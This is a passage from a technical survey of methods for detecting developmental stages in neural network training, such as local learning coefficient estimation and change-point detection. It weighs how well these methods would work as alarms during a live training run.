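The first term in the exponent favours settings with a low loss, and the second favours settings close to w*, with a strength γ that the user chooses. Without the second term, a weight that has no effect on the loss could drift without limit.

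An example with one weight shows why this recovers λ. If the loss is w² and the pull towards w* is negligible, the average loss over the draws is 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, the correct λ for this loss. For a loss of w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), which gives λ = 1/4.

In a network, the estimate multiplies small rises in loss by a large number, nβ. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so an average rise of 0.001 nats gives an estimate of 72.

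To draw the settings, Lau and colleagues use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise.

1. Copy the weights w* from the checkpoint.
2. Compute the loss of the copy on a small batch of examples, and find the direction that lowers it.
3. Move the copy a small step in that direction, and also pull it slightly back towards w*.
4. Add a small random change to every weight. The variance of this noise equals the step size, which keeps it in balance with the other two movements.
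5. Record the loss on the batch and return to step 2.
6. After many rounds, discard the early readings, average the rest, subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

The added noise keeps the copy from settling at a minimum of the loss, so it moves around w* and spends more time where the loss is low.

Lau and colleagues found the estimator accurate on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where the correct value is known from theory. They also tracked the LLC of an image classifier during training. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (a setting that carries part of each step over into the next) all lowered the LLC and improved test accuracy. This happened even in runs whose training losses all fell to about zero, so the LLC showed differences between the networks that the training loss could not.

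### The free-energy argument for stages

The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many settings of the weights produce the same outputs. The theory describes Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over all possible weights and updates it as examples arrive. After n examples, the probability of a region around a low point w* is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy,

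F ≈ nL(w*) + λ ln n.

The most probable region is the one with the lowest free energy. A region can have a low free energy because it fits the data well or because it is very degenerate. The effect of fit grows in proportion to n and the effect of degeneracy only in proportion to ln n, so as n increases, the region that fits better eventually has the lower free energy.

Suppose region A has a loss 0.01 nats higher than region B, but an LLC lower by 20. The two free energies are equal when 0.01n = 20 ln n, which happens at about n = 19,800 examples. Around that point, the odds go from 100 to 1 in favour of A to 100 to 1 in favour of B within about 1,000 examples. During the switch, the loss falls and the LLC rises. If a learner went through several such switches, both curves would change in steps separated by flat stretches.

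The estimator in the previous subsection uses the same formula. Solving the formula for λ gives (F − nL(w*))/ln n, and when β is 1/ln n, n times the average perturbed loss approximates F well.

Networks, however, are trained by gradient descent, which follows a single path through the landscape and so may never reach a better region that a Bayesian learner would switch to. There is also no proof that increasing the number of training steps has the same effect as increasing the number of examples. Hoogland and colleagues therefore use the theory only as an analogy that suggests where to look for stages. They write that, before their study, the link between degeneracy and development had empirical support only in toy models.

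The theory defines the LLC at a local minimum of the loss, but the estimator is also applied to checkpoints from the middle of training, which are usually not at one. One would expect the wandering copy of the network to drift towards lower loss. Hoogland and colleagues still obtained stable estimates throughout training with a strong enough pull towards the checkpoint, but they say why this works is an open problem.

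### Dividing two training runs into stages

In a 2025 study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Hoogland and colleagues applied these ideas to two transformers. One was a language model with two layers of attention heads and about 3 million weights. They trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens of text, saved a checkpoint every 10 steps, and mostly analysed every tenth checkpoint.

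The other transformer had about 50,000 weights and learned in-context linear regression. Each training sequence contained up to eight examples of one hidden rule, which multiplied each of four input numbers by its own coefficient, summed the results and added some noise. The model had to work out the rule from the earlier examples and predict the next output. This is a simple case of in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of the input. The team trained the model for 500,000 steps and estimated the LLC at 190 checkpoints.

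They located the boundaries between stages as follows.

1. They fitted a smooth curve to the LLC estimates using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes nearby points have similar values.
2. They computed the slope of this curve with respect to the logarithm of the step number.
3. They placed a boundary wherever the slope was zero.
4. Where the curve levelled off without turning, the slope might never reach exactly zero. They therefore also accepted a slope within a set tolerance of zero, provided that it was flatter there than at neighbouring checkpoints.

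The logarithm compensates for the LLC changing more slowly as training goes on. A rise of 1 per 1,000 steps counts as a slope of 1 at step 1,000 and 40 at step 40,000. The boundaries depend on the use of the logarithm, the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the tolerance. Once these are fixed, a program can find the boundaries without further human judgement.

The procedure divided the language model's training into five stages.

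| Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Main change found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicting from the current token alone |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common short sequences, use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None |

It also found five stages in the regression model.

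| Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Main change found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Best prediction without using the examples |
| 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning |
| 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Worse predictions on unusually large inputs |
| 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Further specialization, many weights near zero |
| 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None |

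In each model, two of the four boundaries are turning points, where the LLC switches between rising and falling. At the other two, the LLC levels off before continuing in the same direction, so finding them may depend on the tolerance.

### How well the stages match changes in the networks

Hoogland and colleagues tracked several measures of structure and behaviour to find out what happened within each stage. For the language model's first stage, they compared the model's predictions with bigram statistics, which record how often each token follows another in the training text. The predictions came closest to these statistics near step 900, the first stage boundary, when they were only 0.3 nats from the best achievable score.

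During the second stage, the model became much better at completing common sequences of three or four tokens. It also began to use the positional embedding, the part of its input that encodes each token's position. Removing this embedding had almost no effect on the loss before step 900 but raised it afterwards.

The second stage also contained an early sign of the induction circuit. The heads that would later become previous-token and induction heads began to read from and write to the same part of the network's internal representation before the model's outputs or attention patterns measurably changed. This sign might therefore provide more warning than the previous-token head itself, but the researchers identified the relevant heads by what they later became.

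The match with the next two stages is looser. Two heads in the first layer increasingly attended to the previous token throughout both stages, and some heads had begun to do so earlier. Two heads in the second layer started to act as induction heads between steps 8,500 and 17,000, when in-context learning also improved. The boundary at step 8,500 thus divides a continuous process. Hoogland and colleagues could not fully explain why the LLC fell in the third stage.

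In the regression model, the first stage ended shortly before the predictions came closest to zero. Zero is the best guess for a model that ignores the examples, because the hidden coefficients average zero. In-context learning appeared during the second stage. In the third and fourth stages, the model kept improving on ordinary inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Over the same period, many weights in its final normalization layer, which rescales the internal signals, went to zero. Changes to weights elsewhere could then have less effect on the output, which would explain part of the fall in the LLC.

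This fall does not fit the simple staircase picture, in which every switch raises the LLC. The free-energy formula allows a switch to a solution with the same loss and a lower LLC, but no theory yet fully explains why such stages occur or when to expect them.

The matches are evidence that the LLC responds to real changes in the networks, but some are stronger than others. A measure that rises over thousands of steps will overlap with some stage wherever the boundaries fall, so an overlap alone is weak evidence. A minimum close to a boundary, as in the bigram comparison, is harder to attribute to chance. Hoogland and colleagues describe the agreement as rough and their list of changes as incomplete. They also say that future work is needed to show a causal link between degeneracy and development.

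### A boundary is a pause in change

In this procedure, a boundary marks a point where the LLC has stopped changing, so the fast change happens within a stage. For example, the boundary at step 900 comes when the model has largely finished learning bigram statistics, and it marks both the end of that transition and the beginning of the next.

This makes the boundaries poor reference points for scoring an online detector, which can respond only after the curve has left the plateau. If the induction scores started rising only at step 9,500, a delay measured from the boundary at step 8,500 would include 1,000 steps before the rise.

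The size of the change in the LLC is also a poor guide to a stage's importance. The estimate rose by 26.4 while the language model learned bigram statistics, but by only 8.62 while induction heads formed, although that stage was more than nine times as long. An alarm set for the fastest changes in the LLC would detect the bigram stage but could miss the induction-head stage, which researchers have studied most.

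### Other seeds and other measures

Hoogland and colleagues repeated both experiments with five random seeds, which changed the starting weights and batch order. The first four stages of the language model appeared in all five runs. In three of them, the procedure split the fifth stage in two. The team drew no conclusions from this because the LLC estimates are noisy late in training. In the regression model, all five stages appeared with every seed, and the runs differed very little.

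This agreement shows that the stages are not peculiar to one random initialization, but it provides little evidence about other architectures or training data, and the researchers don't claim that the stages are universal. They also suspect that their small vocabulary of 5,000 tokens made the plateau at step 900 more prominent, since each bigram is rarer with a larger vocabulary.

Researchers usually describe the shape of a loss landscape with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. The second derivative is zero both at the minimum of w⁴ and for a weight with no effect, so the Hessian doesn't distinguish them, whereas the LLC is 1/4 for the first and 0 for the second. Common summaries of the Hessian, such as its largest eigenvalues, also depend mostly on the few directions in which the loss curves most sharply.

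In the regression model, these summaries revealed only one of the four stage boundaries. Both the curvature and the LLC rose in the first part of the second stage, but from about step 20,000 the curvature fell while the LLC kept rising. The two measures therefore track different things, but this alone doesn't show that the LLC is the better detector, because the boundaries missed by the Hessian were themselves defined using the LLC. A stronger argument for the LLC is that most of its stages coincide with changes that the team measured in other ways.

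In this model, the loss curve clearly showed the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000, whereas the language model's loss curve showed its boundaries less clearly.

### Later studies of the LLC

A single LLC for the whole network can show that something changed but not where. Hoogland and colleagues note that later work estimates the coefficient for individual parts of a network and for different kinds of data. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2025), Wang, Hoogland and colleagues do this for the attention heads of a two-layer language model. To get the refined LLC of one head, they perturb only that head's weights. They can also measure the loss on a particular kind of text, such as computer code. The resulting curves show heads taking on different roles during training. An alarm based on such a curve would identify a specific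 head.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) examined abilities that appear and then fade. When the training data contained a moderate number of different regression rules, the transformers first learned a general method that also works for new rules, then specialized in the rules in that data. The paper explains this shift by the trade-off between fit and complexity in the free-energy formula, since the specialized solution fits the training data better but is more complex than the general one. Its LLC estimates support this explanation.

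*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. In a small grid world, the network's regret (the gap between its reward and the best possible reward) fell in steps as the LLC rose. The Bayesian argument predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from a very simple environment.

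### Hidden Markov models of training

An earlier approach combined many simple metrics. In *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023), Hu, Chen and colleagues trained networks repeatedly with different random seeds and recorded quantities such as the size, mean and variance of the weights. They then fitted a hidden Markov model to these records. Such a model assumes that a run is always in one of a few hidden states, that each state tends to produce certain readings, and that the probabilities of moving between states are fixed.

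The result is a graph of training, with states as nodes and transitions as edges. Hu and colleagues drew such graphs for grokking tasks, image classification and a language task. Runs that passed through "detour" states took longer to converge than runs that avoided them. A stage boundary in these graphs is a transition between states with different typical metric values, so it doesn't have to coincide with a plateau in any single metric.

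Fitting the map requires finished runs, but a fitted map could in principle assign states to a new run as it proceeds, because the standard equations for hidden Markov models can compute the probability of each state from past readings alone. The map would work only for runs similar to those it was fitted to, and it would have no separate state for a kind of transition that none of those runs contained.

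### Penalized segmentation

Statisticians also have general methods for dividing a finished series, known as offline segmentation. A common version looks for the breakpoints that minimize

(sum of the costs of all segments) + (penalty for the number of breakpoints).

The cost of a segment measures how much its readings differ from one another. For detecting shifts in the mean, the cost is the sum of the squared distances between the readings and the segment's average. Adding breakpoints never increases the lowest total cost, so without a penalty the method would put every reading in its own segment.

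For the six readings 1, 2, 1, 5, 6, 5, the costs are as follows.

| Breakpoints | Lowest total cost | With a penalty of 3 each | With a penalty of 0.1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.33 | 25.33 | 25.33 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 4.33 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 7.17 | 1.37 |

With a penalty of 3, the method places one breakpoint, between the third and fourth readings. With a penalty of 0.1, two breakpoints score better than one, because even a tiny improvement in fit outweighs the penalty for another breakpoint. With a penalty above 24, the method finds no change. The penalty plays much the same role as an online detector's alarm threshold.

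Segmentation also places its breakpoints differently from the LLC procedure. Suppose a metric stays at 10 until step 4,000, climbs steadily to 20 by step 6,000 and then stays there. If segmentation may use only one breakpoint and there are equally many readings before and after the climb, it puts the break near the climb's midpoint, step 5,000. The LLC procedure would put its boundaries in the flat parts on either side of the climb.

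### Change points in grammar scores

Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, used offline methods to study how a language model learns grammar. They trained a model with Meta's OPT architecture on 100 million words and tested its checkpoints on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 categories of English grammar. Each category contains pairs of similar sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "Patrick is irritating to talk to" and "Patrick is about to talk to".

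One study compared a model's perplexity on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each category and checkpoint. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and it should be lower on the grammatical sentences. The study then averaged the gap over the first 30% of the checkpoints and over the last 30%. The average gap was in the right direction in both periods for 34 categories and in the wrong direction in both for 24. It changed from wrong to right in nine categories and from right to wrong in none.

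The team dated the change in each category with two methods. The first segmented the readings with the software library ruptures, using a cost function that also responds to changes in their spread or shape. The team called the second method CUSUM, but it differs from Page's online rule. The team's version computes the average gap before and after each possible change point, then selects the point where the two averages differ most. It can't run during training because the second average includes all later checkpoints.

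This second method also has a statistical weakness. It always returns a change point, even for pure noise. When few readings lie on one side of a candidate, their average is unreliable, so a large difference can arise by chance. With 40 equally noisy readings, the standard error of the difference is more than twice as large for a split after the second reading as for one in the middle. More careful versions of the method correct for this.

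Manna and colleagues excluded some checkpoints at each end, but this may not have been enough. In a run of 30,800 steps, the method put about half of the 67 change points at step 1,250 or earlier and more than a quarter at step 20,000 or later. Ruptures put all 67 between steps 3,450 and 9,750, at only five different checkpoints. The two methods' averages for the three groups also differ.

| Group | Categories | Average change point, "CUSUM" | Average change point, ruptures |
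|---|---|---|---|
| Right throughout | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Wrong early, right late | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Wrong throughout | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

The methods disagree widely on some categories. For the category that tests questions formed from embedded questions, the first method put the change at step 350 and ruptures at step 9,750.

Manna and colleagues based their main results on the first method because it distinguished the groups more clearly. They found that the nine late categories changed significantly later than the others. But they had formed the groups from the same perplexity curves, so this result partly follows from how the groups were defined. Choosing the method because it separated the groups more clearly also makes that separation weaker evidence.

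From these results, they infer that much of the model's grammar, including many of its errors, becomes set in a critical phase that ends around steps 5,000 to 7,000. The dates of the change points found with ruptures fit this well, as does a separate observation that the attention weights of different layers, which had been similar in size, began to diverge around steps 4,000 to 6,000.

The training schedule may have contributed to this timing. The team lists a warm-up of 32,000 steps, during which the learning rate rises to its maximum. If that figure is right, the learning rate was still rising at the end of the period they analysed. The study also used a single random seed, so it can't show whether the phase would come at the same time in another run.

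Manna and colleagues suggest that the persistent errors arise because the model relies on bigram statistics early in training and gets stuck where these are misleading. In the example about Patrick, "about" follows "is" far more often than "irritating" does, which favours the ungrammatical sentence. This explanation is consistent with the bigram stage that Hoogland and colleagues found in a different model. Manna and colleagues considered 14 of the persistent errors suitable for testing it and, by their own reading of the test sentences, found that it fits 12. They propose changing the training strategy around the transition to prevent such errors.

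## What changes when the same curves must be read during training

CUSUM's guarantees assume that readings keep the same distribution until the change and that their noise is independent. Loss and LLC curves meet neither condition, because they move throughout training and their errors are correlated from one checkpoint to the next. The size of those errors can also change with the training schedule. During training, an observer has only the curve so far, and often no earlier run to compare it with.

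### Drift without a transition

Suppose the held-out loss of a run follows the power law L(t) = 2 + 20/√t, where t is the step number, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 nats. The underlying loss is 2.4 at step 2,500, 2.2 at step 10,000 and 2.1 at step 40,000, and it never changes abruptly.

A user takes a reading every 500 steps and averages the ten readings from step 5,500 to step 10,000, which gives an old mean of 2.230. The user then starts a CUSUM designed to detect a fall of one standard deviation, with the threshold of 6.9 from the earlier examples. Without noise, W changes as follows.

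| Step | 10,500 | 11,000 | 11,500 | 12,000 | 12,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.195 | 2.191 | 2.187 | 2.183 | 2.179 |
| Standard deviations below the old mean | 1.75 | 1.98 | 2.19 | 2.38 | 2.57 |
| W | 1.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 8.4 |

The detector raises a false alarm at step 12,500, the fifth reading. A better baseline would only delay it, to step 15,500 if the user had known the exact loss at step 10,000. The loss still falls by 0.2 nats after step 10,000, which is ten standard deviations, so a higher threshold would only delay the alarm further.

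Drift also hides changes in the opposite direction. A sudden rise of 0.1 nats at step 40,000, a jump of five standard deviations, would only bring the loss back to where it was at step 10,000. A CUSUM for detecting rises would not react if it still used the step-10,000 loss as the old mean.

The LLC also drifts, rising by 22.5 between steps 900 and 6,500 in the language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied. A detector for shifts in level would probably trigger somewhere in that stretch and then keep triggering. Stage boundaries in this curve are changes in slope, so an online detector would have to monitor the slope.

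### Noise that carries over between readings

Errors in neighbouring readings are often similar because the weights have moved only a little between them and the evaluation usually uses the same texts. Statisticians call this autocorrelation. In the simplest model, each error is a fixed fraction ρ of the previous error plus fresh noise. Khamesi and colleagues use the multivariate version of this model in the theory behind their detector.

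If ρ is 0.8, errors two readings apart have a correlation of 0.64, errors three apart 0.51, and so on. Over many readings, these correlations multiply the variance of an average by

1 + 2(0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = (1 + 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 9.

Statisticians call this figure the long-run variance. An average of 900 such readings is only about as precise as an average of 100 independent ones.

Ignoring the correlation between successive readings causes many more false alarms. Suppose an alarm sounds when the average of 100 readings exceeds the old mean by three standard errors, calculated as if the readings were independent. If they are independent, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.1%. If successive readings have a correlation of 0.8, the true standard error is almost three times as large, so the threshold is only about one true standard error above the old mean and the chance is about 15%.

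Raising the threshold can restore protection against false alarms, but it lengthens the detection delay. For a CUSUM designed for a shift of one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate falls roughly as e^(−b/9) with the threshold b, instead of e^(−b), so the threshold has to be about 62 instead of 6.9. By the first-order formula, the delay grows from 14 readings to about 124. With a reading every 500 steps, that is 62,000 steps, longer than the language model's entire run.

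A detector that knows the correlation can do somewhat better by subtracting 0.8 times the previous error from each reading. This leaves independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. A sudden jump of one original standard deviation then yields 1.4 nats of evidence at the first reading but only 0.056 at each later one, so the alarm takes about 100 readings. A jump of three standard deviations yields 12.5 nats at the first reading, enough for an immediate alarm. Autocorrelation therefore delays detection most when changes are small or gradual, and many developmental transitions extend over many checkpoints.

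Reading the metric more often doesn't help much when its errors are correlated over time. If the correlation decays exponentially and is 0.8 between readings 500 steps apart, it is 0.98 between readings 50 steps apart. The factor by which this correlation inflates the variance of an average then rises from 9 to about 90, which cancels the benefit of having ten times as many readings.

The dependence between readings can also change. Khamesi and colleagues give an example with two variables. In one process, each variable depends on its own previous value, and in the second, each depends on the other variable's previous value. Both processes can have the same means, variances and correlation between the two variables at any one time, so a detector that monitors only these would miss a switch from one process to the other.

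### A baseline taken from the run itself

When there is no earlier run to learn from, the usual solution is a run-in period, an initial stretch in which the detector only estimates what normal readings look like. Martin and colleagues used 14 days of each patient's smartphone data, after removing day-of-week effects, and started a new 14-day run-in after every alarm. In their simulations with independent daily data, the alarm threshold was about the same for run-ins of 30, 60 and 100 days.

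Training runs leave less time for a run-in. With checkpoints every 100 steps, a run-in of 14 readings takes 1,400 steps, but the language model's first stage lasted only 900. The stage in which previous-token heads formed lasted 2,000 steps. If a detector had raised an alarm at the start of that stage and then begun a new run-in, it would have been inactive for 70% of the stage.

Autocorrelation makes a short run-in less reliable. With 14 readings, the standard error of the estimated mean is 0.27 standard deviations if the readings are independent and 0.67 if they have a correlation of 0.8. A CUSUM for an upward shift of one standard deviation subtracts 0.5 from each reading, so if the estimated mean is too low by more than 0.5, W will climb even though nothing has changed. This happens in about 3% of runs with independent readings and 23% of runs with correlated ones.

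The noise level estimated during the run-in may not last either. A metric usually becomes noisier as the learning rate rises, because larger training steps scatter the weights more. If the noise doubles after the run-in, a limit set at three standard deviations is only 1.5 new standard deviations from the mean, and the chance of a false alarm at each reading rises from about 0.1% to 7%. If the noise halves instead, the limit is wider than necessary, and the detector misses changes that a tighter limit would catch.

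Lowering the learning rate often makes the loss fall quickly without any change that researchers would count as a transition. Hoogland and colleagues trained their language model with a constant learning rate, which avoids this problem, but in their regression model the rate rose during the first half of training and fell during the second. Large language models usually have a changing learning rate too. Developers know the schedule in advance, so they can ignore alarms near a scheduled change, but they will then miss any real transition that happens at the same time.

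### Removing the drift

Differencing replaces each reading with its change since the previous one. On the example loss curve, the loss falls by about 0.005 nats per reading around step 10,000, but the noise in a difference has a standard deviation of 0.028, so it hides most of the drift.

But a lasting jump in level affects only one difference between successive readings. If the noise is independent, a jump of two standard deviations in the readings raises that difference by 1.4 standard deviations of the differences, and later differences return to their old average. A cumulative sum of the differences can't gather further evidence, because it equals the latest reading minus the first.

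Differencing works better for a lasting change in slope, which shifts every later difference. It also works better when noise is strongly correlated, because most of it cancels between neighbouring readings. If the correlation between neighbouring readings is 0.8, the same jump of two standard deviations becomes 3.2 standard deviations of the differenced noise.

After each reading, the detector by Khamesi and colleagues updates an estimate of how the variables depend on their past values and summarizes it in a few numbers. When the dependence changes, these numbers move gradually to new values. The differences between successive values then point in the same direction for a while, so a moving average of them can detect the change. The user has to choose how fast the estimate forgets old readings. Faster forgetting makes the estimate respond sooner but adds noise.

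Detrending subtracts a predicted curve from the readings and monitors what is left. The prediction can use only past readings, so it depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose the example curve is predicted with a straight line in ln t that matches its true level and slope at step 10,000. The true loss is half a standard deviation above the line by step 20,000 and almost two standard deviations above by step 40,000. A detector for rises would eventually raise an alarm because the assumed shape is wrong. Refitting the line after every reading reduces this error but also absorbs part of any slow transition into the fit.

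Hoogland and colleagues measured their slopes in log time, but this does not remove the drift, since the example loss curve still falls in ln t. Log time also makes the detector slower late in training if the window has a fixed width in ln t, because that width covers ten times as many steps at step 50,000 as at step 5,000.

None of these methods can recover information that the metric lacks. In Kakati's image networks, the loss kept falling through the decline, apart from spikes in some runs. Removing the trend from that loss would probably have left little to detect except the spikes.

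### Reference runs

Other runs with the same training set-up can show how the metric usually drifts and how noisy it is at each step, which a single run cannot. A detector can then compare the live run with the average of these reference runs at the same step. Kakati did this with control runs, subtracting their typical drift and setting alarm thresholds from them.

The main burden is compute, because setting thresholds takes several negative runs and checking the false-alarm rate takes many more. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, a detector must raise no alarms in 59 independent negative runs. For a small transformer this may take a few days of computing, but a developer of a large model can rarely repeat the full run even once. Smaller reference runs need less compute, but their transitions, drift and noise may differ from those of the large model.

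The reference runs also have to resemble the run being monitored. Howe found that the grokking forecaster with the best control of false alarms on ordinary runs also lost the most performance when the training recipe changed. It relied on features that were normally informative but that the new recipe had altered. Howe also found that thresholds did not transfer between arithmetic tasks and image classification in either direction. A developer trying out a new recipe therefore has less reason to trust the old thresholds, even though the need for an alarm is greater.

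### Smoothing and filtering

A smoother estimates a curve's value at a given step from readings on both sides of it, while a filter uses only the readings up to that step. The Gaussian process that Hoogland and colleagues fitted to their LLC curves is a smoother, since it used the whole run. An online detector has to use a filter or wait for enough later readings.

Suppose a symmetric smoother covers a distance h on either side of the current point in ln t. To smooth the value at step t, it needs readings up to step t·e^h, so the wait is

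t(e^h − 1) steps.

For h = 0.1, this width is about 1,050 steps at step 10,000 and 5,260 steps at step 50,000. The table applies it to the language model's four stage boundaries. The value of h is illustrative and is not a setting from the study.

| Boundary | Wait in steps | Length of the next stage | Share of the next stage gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 95 | 5,600 | 2% |
| 6,500 | 684 | 2,000 | 34% |
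| 8,500 | 894 | 8,500 | 11% |
| 17,000 | 1,788 | 33,000 | 5% |

The real wait would be longer because, where the curve levels off without turning, the procedure requires the slope to be flatter than at neighbouring checkpoints. With checkpoints every 100 steps, confirming this takes at least one more smoothed value, or about 110 more steps. If the slope is noisy, it takes several more values. For the boundary at step 6,500, a third or more of the stage in which previous-token heads formed would be over before the user could confirm that it had begun.

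A filter gives an estimate immediately, but the estimate describes an earlier point in training. An average over a window of the same total width, ending at step 10,000, describes the curve about 950 steps earlier, so the lag is almost as long as the delay the filter avoids. Halving the width roughly halves the lag but makes the standard error of an estimated slope 2.8 times as large, because the shorter window has fewer readings and they cover a shorter range of steps.

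One can also fit a line to the past window and use its value at the end. This removes the lag when the curve has a steady slope, but the standard error at the end of the line is twice that in the middle. When the curve bends, as it does at a stage boundary, the line continues along the old slope for a while.

A user could also refit the Gaussian process after every checkpoint. Its estimate near the latest checkpoint would still use only past readings and could change as new ones arrive. An apparent plateau at step 8,500 might turn out by step 9,000 to be a brief run of low readings. Any test of such a detector has to use the estimate available at each step, because the final smoothed curve includes the effect of later readings.

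The rule for identifying a transition can depend on the future too. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 60 toy networks and looked for sudden drops in their training loss. The rule smoothed the loss over about ten steps and counted a segment as a transition if the loss fell within it by at least 10% of the total fall over the whole run. Like Howe's first event definition, this rule depends on a value that is unknown until the run ends. Using the fall so far instead would lower the threshold and produce more alarms. For example, if the loss has fallen by 1 nat and will eventually fall by 2, the threshold would be 0.1 nats instead of 0.2.

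The results also depended heavily on the rule. Lakkapragada tested whether the time between transitions depends on the change in free energy. The fitted line sloped upwards with the smoothed loss and downwards with a simpler rule that used no smoothing, so Lakkapragada called the experiment inconclusive. An online detector needs such rules fixed before the run starts, because choosing them afterwards would overstate its performance.

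### The spacing of checkpoints

Checkpoint spacing sets a minimum delay. If the onset is equally likely at any step, the first reading after it comes, on average, half an interval later.

Hoogland and colleagues spaced 100 of the regression model's 190 checkpoints evenly and the other 90 logarithmically. The evenly spaced ones were about 5,000 steps apart, while the first stage lasted only 1,000 steps. Without the logarithmic checkpoints, the whole stage would have fallen between two evenly spaced ones. But the gaps between logarithmic checkpoints grow in proportion to the step number, so a short transition late in training can fall into one of them.

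Published checkpoints of larger models can miss an onset. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examined three language models of about a billion parameters. Induction appeared at about 6 billion tokens in Pythia 1B and 10 billion in OLMo 1B. In OLMoE, it was already present at the first published checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens. Because the exact onset is unknown, OLMoE's checkpoints can't be used to measure a detector's delay.

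The same study found that the attention heads responsible for induction change during training. The two OLMoE heads that were most selective at the first checkpoint responded 165 and 156 times as strongly to the induction pattern as to a baseline. By the end of training, these ratios had fallen to 3 and 1. A researcher who traces induction heads backwards from the finished model may therefore miss the heads that performed induction first. An online monitor should check all heads at every reading, with a higher threshold to allow for the larger number of scores.

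### The cost of the LLC during a run

For the two-layer language model, Hoogland and colleagues used 20 chains for each LLC estimate, each a separate random walk of 200 steps around the checkpoint. Each step used a batch of 100 texts, the same number as a training step, so one estimate takes about as much computing as 4,000 training steps. Training took around 6 hours on one A100 GPU, and estimating the LLC at all checkpoints took around 200 hours on the same kind of GPU.

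At this rate, one GPU needs almost half an hour per estimate, during which a training run on another GPU would advance by about 4,000 steps. The estimate for step 6,500 would arrive at about step 10,500, after the stage in which previous-token heads formed. The chains are independent, so splitting them across 20 GPUs could reduce the lag to about 200 steps. But producing an estimate every 100 steps would take about 40 GPUs, while the training run uses only one.

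For their repeat runs, the team used fewer chains, which reduced the time to about 2 hours per run on TPUs (Google's AI chips). Training each of these models took around 1.5 TPU-hours, so even with fewer chains, the estimation used more compute than the training. Using fewer chains also makes the estimates noisier. With a quarter of the chains, the sampling error roughly doubles.

The regression model needed longer chains, ten of 5,000 steps each. A single estimate processed about 51 million sequences, or 40% as many as the entire training run.

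Hoogland and colleagues report that the compute needed to estimate the LLC seems to grow roughly in proportion to the number of weights. The compute for a training step grows in much the same way, so the ratio between monitoring and training would stay similar in larger models if the chains didn't have to be longer. Estimating the LLC only after a simpler metric has raised an alarm would take less compute. The LLC could then help confirm a transition, but it would not provide the first warning.

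### Calibrating the estimator before the run is over

The sampler's three main settings are the step size, the strength of the pull towards the checkpoint, and the temperature, which controls how far the random noise can raise the loss. Hoogland and colleagues describe what happens when these settings are wrong. If the movement towards lower loss is too strong, the estimate becomes numerically unstable and can grow without limit. If the steps are too small, the chain ends before the estimate has settled. If the pull is too weak, the chain moves away to a better solution.

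The team tried many combinations of settings on final checkpoints, then tested the chosen settings on some earlier ones, because settings that work at the end of training can make the estimates diverge at earlier checkpoints, where the landscape is more complex. A live run has no final checkpoint yet, so the user has to take the settings from a reference run or adjust them along the way. Adjusting them mid-run can shift the curve and create an apparent transition.

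Suitable settings also vary between tasks. Across Lakkapragada's five experiments, the step size ranged from 0.00001 to 0.003 and the number of steps from 400 to 2,000. The scale of the estimates varies too, because it depends on the factor that multiplies the rise in loss. Hoogland and colleagues calculated this factor from the sampler's batch size instead of the number of training examples, so it is only 21.7 for a batch of 100. An alarm threshold from one set-up may therefore be meaningless in another.

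They also reset the random number generator to the same seed at every checkpoint, so each estimate used the same batches and random noise. This made the curve smoother without changing its overall shape, and the difference was barely visible except late in training. Errors shared by all checkpoints cancel in a comparison between two of them, which helps a detector. But the smoothness can make the estimates look more certain than they are. After an alarm, the user could repeat the estimates on both sides of the suspected change with new seeds.

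For the regression model, estimates with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 4.2 on average over training. This is far smaller than the rise of 149 while in-context learning developed, but larger than the rise of 3.56 in the last stage, so two single estimates with different seeds would not reliably show that last rise.

A live detector must also use estimates at checkpoints that aren't minima of the loss. These may be least trustworthy in the middle of a transition, when training can still lower the loss quickly. If the chain reaches weights with a lower loss, the estimate falls and can even become negative. This drop might look like the network becoming simpler, but it means that the chain has left the neighbourhood of the checkpoint. Plotting the running estimate for each chain, as Hoogland and colleagues recommend, helps reveal such failures. They suggest that in the middle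 of training the estimator may measure the LLC of a different landscape in which the current weights are at a critical point.

### Transitions that the LLC misses

Even a precise LLC curve would miss some transitions. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to appear between separate plateaus. For example, the early sign of the induction circuit appeared within the language model's second stage, with no boundary to mark it.

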